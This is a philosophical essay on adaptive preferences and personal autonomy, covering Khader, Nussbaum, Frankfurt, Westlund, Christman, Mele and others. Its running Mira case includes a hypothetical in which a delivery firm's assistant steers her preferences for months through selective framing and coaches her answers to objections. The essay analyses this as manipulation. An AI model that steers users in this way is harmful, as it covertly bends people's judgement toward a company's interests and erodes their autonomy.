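The philosopher Serene Khader turned this approach into a definition in her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. An adaptive preference, as she defines it, meets three conditions. It conflicts with its holder's basic flourishing, the holder formed it under conditions bad for basic flourishing, and we could expect the holder to change it if they examined it under better conditions.

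The preference must conflict with basic flourishing, which people can achieve without living an ideal life. A mother's preference for always eating last in a household that is short of food might qualify, but preferring a dull job to an interesting one normally would not.

The condition about how preferences form excludes people whose dangerous preferences have nothing to do with deprivation. A well-off mountaineer who risks losing her fingers to frostbite may be making a mistake, but a lack of other options did not lead her to want to climb.

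Under Khader's definition, calling a preference adaptive involves predicting that it would change in better conditions, and this prediction can be false. The definition does not cover a nun who grew up hungry and now fasts so strictly that it harms her health, if she would go on fasting amid plenty after hearing every argument against it. The prediction matters only in combination with the claim about flourishing. Someone who moves to a rich suburb may begin to want a bigger car, but this hardly shows that she was badly off without one.

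None of the conditions mentions autonomy. Enoch and Rosa Terlazzo, however, connect adaptive preferences with a loss of autonomy, which they trace to injustice or to a shortage of options. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, resists theories that make decent social conditions part of what autonomy is, because liberal theories use autonomy to limit paternalism. If people lacked autonomy whenever their society oppressed them, the most oppressed people would also have the least protection against well-meaning interference.

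Khader's reasons for caution are mostly practical. Overriding oppressed people can reinforce the belief that they are poor judges of their own interests. It can also relieve one kind of oppression by making another worse. Restrictions on beauty practices, for example, might reduce sexist pressure on many women while depriving disabled women of a way to resist the idea that they have no sexuality. A reformer who ignores resistance also loses information, because the people affected can often foresee drawbacks that nobody else has noticed.

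For this reason, a preference that meets the definition gives an outsider grounds to start a conversation. Suppose a development worker suspects that the mother who eats last has an adaptive preference. She would ask what the custom means to the family, whether the mother agrees that she is going short, and what would happen if she took more. The mother might reply that her husband would hit her, in which case a lecture on nutrition would be useless and possibly dangerous. She might say that she has never thought about it. Or she might explain that she eats while she cooks, and the suspicion would be mistaken. The two can then look for a change that the mother would accept, and the worker may have to revise her ideas about what the mother needs.

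### Bargains that look like submission

The philosopher Uma Narayan objects that outsiders too readily treat women who accept oppressive customs as dupes of patriarchy. Khader discusses Narayan's example of women who veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine, which attracts money only while the women are visibly pure. These women have what Narayan calls "real stakes" in the custom, and abolishing the shrine would make them poorer, though an outsider might think they have absorbed the belief that they ought to hide themselves. They are bargaining with patriarchy, a phrase Khader credits to Deniz Kandiyoti.

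Khader accepts much of this objection, and her definition can accommodate it. If a woman's only income for food depends on veiling, then preferring to veil serves her basic flourishing, and the problem is the options she has. Asking what she would want if the income did not depend on the veil could reveal more, although she may not know, and some women would keep it for religious reasons.

People can also bargain and undervalue themselves at the same time. One of these women might veil for the money and still believe that unveiled women deserve contempt. Narayan's objection therefore shows that outward compliance is very weak evidence of adaptation, but not that nobody adapts in the way Sen describes. H. E. Baber takes the bargaining explanation much further and doubts that adaptive preferences form a special class.

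### Disabled people's reports of good lives

Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they don't want to be rid of their disabilities. Others often dismiss this testimony as adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), objects that the dismissal assumes what it needs to prove. Getting used to something distorts a person's judgement only if the thing is bad for her, and the testimony was supposed to help settle whether disability is bad for people. The same reasoning would let someone dismiss what gay people in a hostile society say when they report being glad to be gay.

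This is a strong objection to inferring that a person is wrong about her situation just because she has got used to it. Khader's definition is less exposed, because it requires a conflict with basic flourishing. People need to get around and communicate, and wheelchair users and signers do both. The definition also forecasts that better conditions would change the person's preference, but many disabled people would keep their view of their lives under much better conditions. This defence works only if the account of flourishing is fair. If people who have never been disabled assume that walking or hearing is itself a basic need, they will build the prejudice that Barnes complains of back into the definition.

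Jessica Begon, in *What Are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), instead distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to their holder's interests from preferences that are a poor guide to what society owes her. Suppose a wheelchair user is happy at home in a town whose buses have no ramps. She may be entirely right that her life is good, but the council cannot infer from this that it owes her no ramp. Begon's distinction lets one believe disabled people about their own lives without using their contentment as an excuse for inaction. It is less helpful in Sen's case of the widows, where the question is how they were actually faring.

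### Who decides what flourishing is

Nussbaum wants to avoid two extremes. Subjective welfarists treat all existing preferences as an equally good basis for political principles, so they have no objection to Jayamma's wages as long as she has none. Platonists, in Nussbaum's sense, give people's desires no role in justifying what is good, so they have little interest in what Jayamma thinks of any reform. Nussbaum defends her own list of central capabilities with an independent argument, but she expects it to agree largely with what people want when they are informed and unafraid. She also asks governments to secure capabilities while leaving people free not to use them, so that, for example, everyone can eat well but anyone may fast.

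One could try to avoid such a list by correcting preferences through a neutral procedure, such as ideal deliberation. The economist John Harsanyi's version requires a state of mind suited to rational choice. Nussbaum asks what that state of mind would be for Vasanti. It would presumably include freedom from fear and a sense of her own worth, which are values. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly reflects on the facts without evaluative language. He considered a rich man who had grown up poor in the Depression and still ate stale bread, and thought the procedure would weaken the man's exaggerated desire to save. But Brandt can't call that desire exaggerated without already having a view about how much one should care about money.

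Nussbaum makes the same point with videos that self-employed women in Ahmedabad made for other poor women. Viewers saw women like themselves working as health workers and gained the confidence to try new things. Other videos could just as effectively teach women to stay indoors and expect beatings. We approve of one result and deplore the other because we think self-respect is good. A description of how people watch videos would not distinguish the two results.

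These arguments show that Nussbaum's opponents also depend on values, but not that her values are the right ones. Khader tries to reduce the disagreement by keeping the idea of basic flourishing minimal and vague enough for people from different cultures to accept, and by working out the details with those affected. This seems likely to succeed for food, clean water and safety from violence, but less likely for paid work outside the home, which some women value highly and others regard as an extra burden. Outsiders should have less confidence in a diagnosis of adaptation the further it moves from bodily needs.

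### A proposal from medical ethics

Heidarifar (2026), in *Before we judge the preference*, argues that medical ethicists should first ask how a patient came to live in a world where her preference seemed viable or necessary, rather than whether the preference is distorted. Starting with the second question tends to lead clinicians either to override the preference for the sake of her welfare or to accept it because it makes sense to her. The underlying paper, *Adaptive preferences in medicine* (2026), calls the recommended approach a "subjectivity-first" account. It focuses on both the norms and material conditions that limit what seems possible and how each patient interprets and copes with them.

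Heidarifar wants clinicians to ask how a patient's preference came to make sense, whether she has realistic alternatives, and, if she has none, what would have to change. For example, a cleaner might ask for stronger painkillers and refuse a knee operation because she has no sick pay and cannot afford six weeks off work. Her refusal makes sense, she has no realistic alternative, and her employer's sick leave policy would have to change. A clinician who only assessed whether she was competent and well informed could miss this.

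The account resembles Khader's method in that both look for ways to improve a person's options. But the doctor still has to decide whether to write a prescription this afternoon, and Heidarifar accepts that the questions do not yield a single answer. If the employer will not change the policy, the doctor must still choose between respecting the refusal and pressing for the operation, although she now understands the choice better.

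### Mira's upbringing

In history D, Mira's family raised her never to expect to travel, so Elster's idea of reversal is of little use. She resembles the women in Andhra Pradesh whom Nussbaum mentions. They saw nothing wrong with having no bus service, since they had never known anything else.

Sen would ask what Mira can do without a bus. If a doctor makes house calls, she has friends next door and she works from home, staying put does her no obvious harm, and her preference for deliveries is good evidence of what suits her. If the nearest clinic is in town and she goes for weeks without seeing anyone, the same preference is much weaker evidence, because deliveries would bring her food but not treatment or company.

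Under Khader's definition, it also matters whether Mira's family was comfortable and liked staying at home, could not afford the fares, or let its sons travel but kept its daughters in. If her basic flourishing is at risk and her family had few choices, the council could offer her a few months of free travel, perhaps with a neighbour for company, and talk to her before and after. If she tried it and still preferred deliveries, the case for calling her preference adaptive would lose most of its support. If she declined, the council would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the experience of neighbours with similar upbringings who had used the bus.

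Begon's distinction applies even if Mira is right that she has a good life at home. The town may still owe its residents a way to reach a clinic. Doubts about whether her answer is good evidence of her well-being do not justify the council in leaving it out of the count, or in putting her on a bus against her will.

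## The view that a preference is one's own if one endorses it on reflection

Sen, Nussbaum and Khader need some view of what a decent life contains before they can call a preference suspect, and people disagree about this. Endorsement accounts try to avoid relying on such a view. They count a preference as a person's own if she accepts or identifies with it on reflection, whatever the preference is for. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed the idea in the 1970s, and most later theories of personal autonomy either build on it or begin by criticizing it.

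### Three addicts

Frankfurt observed that people have attitudes towards their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, while a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a person's will as whichever desire produces action, and a second-order volition as a wish that a particular desire be one's will. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting it to make her take the drug. She would have a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition that it be her will.

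Three addicts can have the same craving and all give in to it, but differ in how they regard it. The unwilling addict wants a different desire to move him. The willing addict is happy for the craving to move him. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, does not care which of his desires moves him. The unwilling addict's will is not free because it is not the will he wants, and the wanton's is not free because he wants no will in particular. The willing addict's case is less clear, because he has the will he wants, but the craving would have moved him even if he had hated it. This seems to have mattered to Frankfurt in 1971, when he wrote, in a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page, that people can feel a lack of freedom on realising that their will matches their volitions by "only a happy chance".

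Frankfurt later seems to have worried less about how people come to have their desires. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), he allows that causes outside a person's control, or even blind chance, could produce the inner harmony that constitutes free will. The person must be wholehearted, which means that she acts on the desire she wants to act on and has no higher-order desire that conflicts with it. For Frankfurt, what matters is "our current effort to define and to manage ourselves", not how she became wholehearted.

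Identifying with a desire also turns it into a reason. Frankfurt imagines having a sudden urge to kill a son he loves. Because he rejects the urge completely, it gives him no reason to act on it, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. Most desires need no scrutiny, because people identify with them by default and hardly notice.

### Dworkin's added condition

Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, agrees that autonomous people identify with the influences that motivate them, but adds constraints on how they come to do so. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, calls the two parts of this theory authenticity and procedural independence. A preference is authentic if the person identifies with it after critical reflection. Her identification is procedurally independent if nothing has influenced it in a way that makes it alien to her. Hypnosis and subliminal messages would violate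 this condition, but a good teacher's influence would not. Dworkin admits that a theory needs more than an ad hoc list to separate the influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them but, as Colburn notes, he offers no general account of the difference.

Dworkin later redefined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them. One of his reasons was that a brainwasher damages someone's ability to identify with things, as well as her particular identifications. Vice objects that a person could have this capacity all her life and never use it. The earlier version is also more useful for judging a single preference, since someone who can reflect very well may not have reflected on that preference.

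### Leaving the verdict to the person

On Dworkin's theory, an autonomous person may be a saint or a sinner, a leader or a follower. Dworkin defends this neutrality because people give meaning to their lives in many ways, and a theory that favored some of these ways over others would be unlikely to win general agreement. He also worries that requiring people to be independent of others would make autonomy incompatible with love, loyalty and commitment.

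Another argument for the endorsement view concerns paternalism. Killmister points out in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that if some desires fail to be autonomous because of their content, someone who forcibly stops others from acting on them is not overriding an autonomous choice, and so would not even count as a hard paternalist. On an endorsement account, her victims can complain that she overrode what they themselves cared about.

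The view also fits how people's preferences ordinarily develop. Nobody chooses their first desires, and many people come to value things that others once forced on them. Suppose a girl's parents make her practise the piano every day, and at thirty she plays every evening because she loves it. It would be strange to tell her that the love is not really hers. Vice argues more generally that if compelled beliefs and desires could never become a person's own, people would be helpless in the face of their histories.

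### Acknowledging and approving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy distinguishes two meanings of "identify". Identifying with a desire can mean acknowledging that it is part of oneself, and in this sense an addict can identify with a craving that ruins his life. It can also mean approving of the desire, but approval is too strict a test of whether a desire is one's own. A man can be fully responsible for his quick temper without approving of it, and hardly anyone approves of everything about themselves.

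The best reply is that there is a middle ground between endorsing a motive and rejecting it. Vice borrows a distinction between endorsing a motive and appropriating it, where a person appropriates a motive if she is willing to include it in her sense of who she is, perhaps with regret. Frankfurt similarly says that people may accept their desires with approval or in "weary resignation", and that either is enough to make the desires their own as long as they make no determined effort to dissociate themselves from them.

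This deals with the quick temper, but it makes the test very easy to pass. Many of the women in Sen's and Nussbaum's examples seem to have accepted their situation wearily. Frankfurt compares the inner harmony he describes to acquiescence in being the person one is, an ideal he finds in Spinoza. This gives some support to Zimmerman's complaint that the theory has Stoic tendencies. Killmister reports that the philosophers Michael Bratman and David Velleman both noticed that depression can produce a second-order volition. Someone too dejected to want anything different may go along with her strongest desire, but it is doubtful that this makes the desire her own.

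### What vouches for the higher desire

If a first-order desire needs the endorsement of a second-order volition, that volition would seem to need the endorsement of a third-order one, and so on without end. If the series stops somewhere, nothing endorses the last desire in it. In his introduction to the essay collection *Free Will*, Watson (1982) writes that higher-order desires are just further desires, with no special authority unless the person identifies with them too. Frankfurt had hoped to explain identification through higher-order desires, so he could not use identification to explain their authority.

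Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the regress by committing decisively to one of her desires. When critics called this arbitrary, he explained that a commitment is decisive if she makes it without reservation and sees no reason to keep deliberating, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Similarly, someone who has added up a bill twice and has no remaining doubts does not stop checking arbitrarily. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters grants that Frankfurt's repairs stop the regress but argues that they fail as criteria of personhood.

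The reply explains why a person may reasonably stop reflecting. It is less clear why other people should treat her stopping point as authoritative, since her doubts may have run out because someone worked to remove them. Wholeheartedness may also be the wrong ideal. The encyclopedia mentions Edwina Barvosa-Carter's view that ambivalence is unavoidable for many people of mixed race, who inherit conflicting traditions and commitments. This ambivalence does not seem to make their decisions any less their own.

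*Free Agency* (Watson 1975) instead drops the hierarchy of desires and distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, that is, judging it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. Watson also compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks celibacy will give him the most fulfilling life, though he admits that he is giving something up. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, so he sees no loss in abstaining. They have similar desires and behave alike, but only the second is estranged from his desires. On this theory, a motive is someone's own because it comes from her judgement of what is worthwhile. This judgement may need reasons, which concern the thing she values, but it does not need a higher-order desire to endorse it.

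Bratman explains endorsement in terms of long-term plans. On his account, as Killmister describes it, a person endorses a desire when she has a self-governing policy of treating it as justifying action. For example, she might have a policy of giving weight to her wish for exercise whenever she plans her week. Such policies give her life continuity over time, which a passing mood cannot do, so they have a better claim to represent her than a desire that is merely about another desire. The policy must also treat the desire as indicating something worth pursuing, so an addict who takes a drug only to get rid of the craving does not endorse the craving in Bratman's sense.

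Both proposals explain the source of the authority better than Frankfurt's account does. But a person's values and policies can also come from their upbringing.

### Endorsed subservience

Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife puts her husband first in everything. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, she buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to another city for his job, and he does not defer to her in return. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Andrea Westlund points out that the wife passes Frankfurt's test, because she seems entirely wholehearted about her role.

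The obedient wife in Marilyn Friedman's example is less contented than Hill's. She dislikes washing up but wants to have only obedient wishes. A hierarchical theory favours her wish for obedience because it is of a higher order. Friedman thinks the dislike may better express who she is, and Colburn agrees, because the wife's upbringing seems to have given her the wish for obedience. Friedman's example suggests that the higher-order desire need not be the more authentic one, and Hill's suggests that agreement between the levels is not enough to make a desire authentic.

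Friedman's solution is to give no level priority and to ask how well a person's desires of every order fit together. This removes the bias against the wife who resents the dishes, but it also counts the Deferential Wife as autonomous, because her desires fit together very well. Friedman accepts some verdicts of this kind. She thinks a woman who stays with an abusive partner could be doing so autonomously if she has considered and rejected the alternatives. Susan Babbitt replies that a self defined by habitual servility cannot be autonomous. Many people will sympathise with Babbitt, but her reply gives up neutrality about the content of preferences.

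Westlund tries to keep the view that a preference is one's own if one endorses it on reflection. She holds that women can be freely and authentically committed to norms that subordinate them, provided they are answerable to others for the commitment. Suppose a friend asks the Deferential Wife why her own friendships count for so little. If she can only repeat that her husband wants to move, and does not see that the question calls for an answer from her, she is not answerable for her deference. Another woman might run her household in the same way, but defend it on religious grounds and take the friend's objections seriously. Her deference would be her own even if the friend remained unconvinced.

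This reply seems the most promising because it distinguishes between two women who want the same things without judging whether they should want them. In practice, though, a shy woman, or one whose husband is listening, may say nothing even when she has a lot to say, so an outsider should not take her silence to mean that she isn't answerable.

### Owning what one rejects

Killmister considers the opposite case, in which people disown a desire but still regard it as part of who they are. The main example is the character Woody Allen plays in his films, who knows his neurotic desires are unreasonable but thinks they express his true self and are therefore worth acting on. Killmister calls this authentic alienation. A more everyday example is Sally, who is afraid of flying. She knows driving is more dangerous, but if she sees strong emotions as a guide to how she should live, she may think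 her fear gives her a good reason to drive.

Sally is fully autonomous if endorsing a desire means treating it as a reason, but not autonomous at all if it means not being alienated from the desire. Neither verdict seems right, so Killmister separates two questions that the person answers by her own standards: whether the desire is reasonable, and whether it is a reason for action. The answers can differ for a long time. Visitors to a science exhibit who drank from a fountain in a clean, unused toilet bowl kept feeling disgust even though they acknowledged that nothing about it was disgusting.

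This allows a finer classification of addicts than Frankfurt's. All four in the table take the drug.

| Addict | Thinks the craving reasonable | Thinks it a good enough reason to take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | Yes | Yes |
| Unwilling | Yes | No |
| Doubly unwilling | No | No |
| Authentically alienated | No | Yes |

Killmister considers the doubly unwilling addict less autonomous than either of the mixed cases. Authentic alienation is therefore more a reason to refine the endorsement view than to abandon it, since a preference can be a person's own in one respect and not in another.

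### Mira's approval of her own preference

In history E, the delivery firm's assistant steered Mira for months by selective framing. Suppose she thinks it over one evening and sincerely approves of the result. She likes being someone who stays in, wants this preference to guide what she tells the council, and feels no conflicting desire.

By Frankfurt's standard, the preference is Mira's own, because her desires agree at every level and he disregards how they came to agree. Appealing to her values gives the same result, because she now judges a quiet life at home to be good. Watson raised this difficulty when he asked whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth to like their place in society, might have effective second-order volitions. He conceded that his own theory was open to the same objection. Bratman requires a settled policy, but several months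 may be long enough for Mira to acquire one. She also thinks her preference is reasonable and treats it as a reason, so it passes both of Killmister's tests.

Westlund's requirement that a person be ready to answer for her preferences might reveal more. If a neighbour asked Mira about the friends she used to meet in town, she might realise that she had hardly thought of them for months, and reconsider. But she might also answer well, because the buses really were late and an assistant that has talked to her every day could have taught her replies to the obvious objections. Being ready to answer for a preference protects a person best when her critics raise a point that the manipulator did not prepare her for.

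Most of the other hard cases contain some sign that something is wrong. The unwilling addict hates his craving, Friedman's wife resents the dishes, and even the Deferential Wife has strikingly few interests of her own. Mira, however, may have plenty of interests and no regrets. The assistant has influenced the judgements she would use to assess its influence, so she will endorse the outcome more completely the more thoroughly it has steered her. She could end up with the same desires, values and policies in history F, where the assistant gave her accurate reasons and she checked them. A theory based only on her present attitudes to her preference would then imply the same verdict on E and F.

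A defender of the view might accept that the preference is Mira's own in both histories, and say that we can blame the firm for its behaviour without denying that the preference is hers. A man may meet his wife because a friend lied to get him to a party, and his love for her is still his own. But that lie only led to a meeting, and he then judged for himself what she was like. The assistant affected how Mira weighed the bus against staying at home, which is the judgement her endorsement was supposed to confirm.

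The other possibility is that Mira's endorsement does not count because of what produced it. Killmister agrees that indoctrinated endorsement is not enough, and requires that the endorsement would survive fuller knowledge. Dworkin could say that the steering violated procedural independence, though he would have to explain what is wrong with selective framing when an enthusiastic friend also dwells on the things she likes. On either answer, whether Mira's approval counts depends on something besides her present state of mind. On Dworkin's, it depends on how she came to approve, which John Christman and Alfred Mele make part of autonomy itself.

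## The view that a preference's history decides whether it is one's own

Historical accounts make autonomy depend partly on how a person came to have her preference. The philosophers John Christman and Alfred Mele developed the two versions discussed most in the 1990s. Christman asks how the person would regard the way her preference formed, while Mele asks whether the process bypassed her powers of self-control.

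### Whether she would have resisted

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, thinks a person's desires can pass Friedman's test of fitting together without being her own. Thorough brainwashers could give someone a coherent set of desires that led her to keep developing her life in the direction they had chosen, so that even a wholly coherent life could be the product of manipulation.

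Christman's account has three conditions, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist the desire's development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted it if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not arise, or would not have arisen, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
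3. her self-reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Suppose a man dislikes cyclists because his newspaper reports every accident they cause and hardly any that drivers cause. If he had noticed this while his dislike was growing, he would have discounted the stories, so the dislike fails condition 1. A woman who loves opera because a friend kept buying her tickets is different. If she had realised that the friend was trying to get her to like it, she would have laughed and gone along with it, so her love of opera meets the condition.

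Condition 2 deals with the regress that troubled Frankfurt. Someone under hypnosis might watch a desire form without resisting it, but only because the hypnosis has disabled her reflection. Rationality in condition 3 requires only that her beliefs not be manifestly inconsistent and that her preferences be transitive. Christman does not require her to be right about what is worth wanting, because that would separate autonomy from the decisions and judgements that real people make.

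On this account, no way of forming preferences is bad in itself. Christman thinks that for any process a critic says destroys autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices to come about in that way. A man terrified of dentists might hire a hypnotist, for instance. Christman therefore does not need the list of bad influences that Dworkin was reluctant to rely on. But the verdict often depends on what someone would have done if she had been paying attention, which even she may not know. When an influence works slowly, the verdict can also depend on which moment one considers. A month after joining a cult, a recruit may welcome treatment that she would have resisted on her first day.

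### Getting stuck with a desire

Mele's main objection is that the three conditions concern only the past. He imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who decides, after careful reflection, to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience certain phenomena directly. She succeeds. Later she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought and judges that she ought to get rid of the desire at once, but she cannot. On Christman's account she is still autonomous with respect to the desire, because she worked to develop it and did not resist its development.

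Mele concludes that developing a desire autonomously is different from possessing it autonomously. He proposes that someone autonomously possesses a desire only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge that shedding it would be best. In correspondence with Mele, Christman said he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well as in the past. This requirement helps only partly, since Alice now seems to reason perfectly well about the drug.

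Weimer (2009) argues in *Beyond History* that Mele's condition is still too weak. He describes another researcher who has enough willpower to give up heroin if she ever decided to, but whose addiction stops her from considering the question rationally, or at all. She never judges it best to stop, so she meets Mele's condition, yet she is as stuck as Alice. Weimer therefore also requires that a person be disposed and able to review a desire when new evidence gives reason to.

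A person can have firm convictions and still be autonomous. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other, and his values may well have been his own even if he could not give them up. But suppose that, the evening before he defended them at the Diet of Worms, someone had brought him reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the relevant passages into the Bible. If Luther had been unable to take in this evidence, we would have more reason to doubt that he was governing himself. So even those who think autonomy requires the right history have reason to deny that the right history is enough.

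### Christman's later test

Christman's later, revised test, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, is that a person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how she developed it would make her deeply alienated from it. She is alienated from a trait if she feels constricted by it as though by an external force, has diluted or conflicted motivation to act on it, and wants to repudiate and change it. His example is a woman who is devoted to revolutionary politics only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow her politics on discovering this, her autonomy is in question.

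On Christman's account, a person must judge a trait itself in light of how she acquired it, rather than judge only its origin. She might think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how she turned out. She reflects on one part of her character at a time, so she does not have to detach herself from all of it at once. Her reflection must be free of factors that guarantee its result, such as drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation, or an education that left little room for questions. She must also be able to change any trait from which she is alienated.

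The two accounts can give different results. The cult recruit would have resisted on her first day, so her new faith fails the 1991 conditions. If she now learned exactly how the cult had won her over and was grateful, she might pass the later test. In 1991 Christman had raised a similar problem for the philosopher Robert Young's proposal that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it once she knows how it arose. Christman objected that sufficiently fierce conditioning could make her identify with it even then. The later test is close to Young's proposal, so it depends heavily on the rule against distorted reflection. Applying that rule to the recruit requires deciding whether the cult has distorted her reflection or only changed her mind, which is much the same question as whether her faith is her own.

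The reflection in Christman's test is hypothetical, which a reviewer of his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* criticises in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. A person who has never wondered how to live could count as fully autonomous, provided she would not be alienated from her commitments if she did. Other people could also decide for her whether she is autonomous, by working out what she would think. This is hard to reconcile with Christman's view that people should speak for themselves in politics. The objection seems fair for politics, but requiring actual reflection would disqualify many ordinary preferences that nobody has reason to doubt.

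### Quante's defence of identification

Christman prefers non-alienation to identification because identifying with a trait can mean either acknowledging it or wholeheartedly endorsing it. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, replies that "alienation" is similarly ambiguous. If even slight alienation rules out autonomy, the non-alienation test is about as demanding as wholeheartedness. If only deep alienation does, nearly everyone passes, since Christman describes the alienated person as unable to present even a minimally settled sense of herself to others.

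Quante argues that Christman makes his own view look moderate by comparing it with the strictest version of its rival. People can have many attitudes between loving a trait and being torn apart by it. Someone who reflects on her ambition, for example, may approve of it with reservations, mildly dislike it, think it doesn't matter, or be undecided. An identification theory could accept qualified approval, which is a standard real people can meet.

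Quante goes further and argues that a person's autonomy does not depend on whether she approves of her traits. She exercises autonomy in judging a trait, even if she judges it unfavourably. Deep alienation is incompatible with autonomy only because it impairs her ability to act. Quante would therefore presume that people are autonomous unless someone gives a specific reason to doubt it, rather than list positive conditions they have to meet.

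This is a good argument that non-alienation is not much better than identification as a test. It does not address the other half of Christman's test, that a person should reflect in light of her preference's history. A defender of identification could adopt that half and ask whether a person would still approve of her preference if she knew where it came from. And if people are autonomous by default, evidence that someone had brainwashed them would be an obvious reason to doubt their autonomy.

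### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known argument, from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, uses a case that Pugh (2020) sets out in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*. Ann is an extremely productive philosopher, and her colleague Beth is not. One night, brainwashers secretly give Beth Ann's hierarchy of values and eradicate all the values that compete with it. Beth wakes up psychologically just like Ann, with a passion for philosophy that she reflects on critically and embraces.

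Historical theorists think that when Ann sits down to work, she is autonomous in a way that Beth is not. If they are right, autonomy cannot depend only on a person's present psychology, because Ann and Beth have the same present psychology. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say either that Beth is as autonomous as Ann or that the two differ psychologically after all.

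The second reply, which David Shoemaker has defended, is that brainwashing may always damage the ability to examine one's own values. Weimer answers that it need not. The brainwashers can leave Beth's powers of reflection intact and make her new values so central that she judges everything else by them. She will ask whether her holidays leave enough time for philosophy, but seldom whether philosophy is worth the time. People with deep convictions that nobody implanted treat those convictions in much the same way.

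Weimer also suspects that the case is a problem for Christman's later test. Suppose Beth learns about the brainwashers. Since she is psychologically just like Ann, she will react as Ann would if told the same about herself. If Ann loves philosophy so much that the news would make her furious with the brainwashers but no less devoted to her work, Beth will feel the same, and both pass. Christman's test includes information about the past, but a person's present attitudes determine how she responds to it. His 1991 account seems to give the answer historical theorists want, because the old Beth would presumably have resisted if she had been awake to see what was happening.

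### Bypassing and values one cannot shed

According to Mele, Beth lacks autonomy because others have compelled her to have her new values. Weimer reports two main conditions in Mele's definition of this kind of compulsion. The person must have acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and the bypassing must have left her practically unable to shed it.

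The relevant capacities include assessing and revising one's values rationally and identifying with values after informed, critical reflection. An influence bypasses these capacities if they play no part in how it produces a value. A friend who argues Beth into working harder has to convince her, but the brainwashers do not. A value is practically unsheddable during some period if the person's psychology prevents her from voluntarily bringing about the conditions in which she could give it up, and those conditions will not arise otherwise. Mele's example is a devoted father who could not make himself stop loving his children.

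Both parts are necessary for compulsion. The father's love is unsheddable, but his capacities presumably helped form it over the years. An advertising tune might give a shopper a taste for a brand without engaging her judgement, but if she can drop that taste once she thinks about it, nobody has compelled her to like the brand.

Mele makes two exceptions. Bypassing doesn't count if the person arranged it, as when a smoker asks a hypnotist to make him hate cigarettes. It also doesn't count if she has, or used to have, other attitudes that would support identifying with the new value, unless those attitudes are unsheddable products of bypassing that she didn't arrange. So if Beth had always wished, before the brainwashing, that she cared about philosophy as Ann does, her new values might be her own.

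Weimer points out that Alice's desire for heroin does not count as compelled under this definition, because she chose her addiction and so nothing bypassed her capacities. Yet Mele used Alice to show that a person can lose autonomy over a desire she chose. The definition covers only one way in which a value can fail to be one's own, and a complete theory would also need something like Weimer's condition.

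### Agents without a past

If autonomy requires the right sort of history, a being with no history could not be autonomous. Mele tests this with Athena, what philosophers call an instant agent, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with beliefs, desires and values. She played no part in acquiring these attitudes, but she can think about them and drop any that she dislikes. It is hard to see what more she would need to govern herself.

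Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, handles the case by distinguishing positive from negative historical requirements. Under a positive requirement, an agent must have had a certain kind of past, which Athena lacks. A negative requirement only rules out certain kinds of past, such as one in which manipulators replaced the agent's values. Athena meets it because nothing has ever happened to her. Mele adopts only a negative requirement, so he can say that Athena is autonomous and Beth is not.

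Mele does not claim that Athena is possible. On the philosopher Donald Davidson's view of the mind, a creature that suddenly came into existence in this way would have no thoughts. He therefore also imagines "minutelings". In this case, scientists grow a cloned body, keep it unconscious for years, and then merge it with a copy of a real person's psychology, including false memories that match the person's real ones. The resulting being lives for at most a minute. Mele says he is agnostic about whether a minuteling would be morally responsible for a decision it made. Most people's intuitions are probably no firmer, so I would not rely much on such cases.

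Instant agents still raise some difficulty for the historical view. Beth and Athena both begin the day with values they did nothing to form. If that does not matter for Athena, one can ask why it matters for Beth. The natural answer is that Beth already had values, and the brainwashers destroyed them. Mele emphasises this loss in his favourite examples, where someone works hard for years to become kind and manipulators give her a killer's values overnight. But a critic can reply that this is a terrible wrong to the earlier person, which does not yet show that anything is defective about what the later person wants.

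Mele could answer that Beth's new values reflect the brainwashers' plan for her, whereas Athena's reflect nobody's. This is persuasive when somebody is behind the change, but less so if a stroke happens to leave Beth with the same values, since no one planned that. Yet the stroke bypassed her capacities just as the brainwashers did, so it should matter equally if bypassing is the problem. A historical theorist must either say that brain damage can take away people's autonomy in the same way or make the manipulator's intentions part of the theory. Pugh, who rejects historical conditions, thinks that unintentional influences can undermine autonomy too.

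### Everyone's first values

Critics also point out that parents instil a child's first values before the child can assess anything. If Beth's values are not her own because others gave them to her, it might seem that nobody's values are their own.

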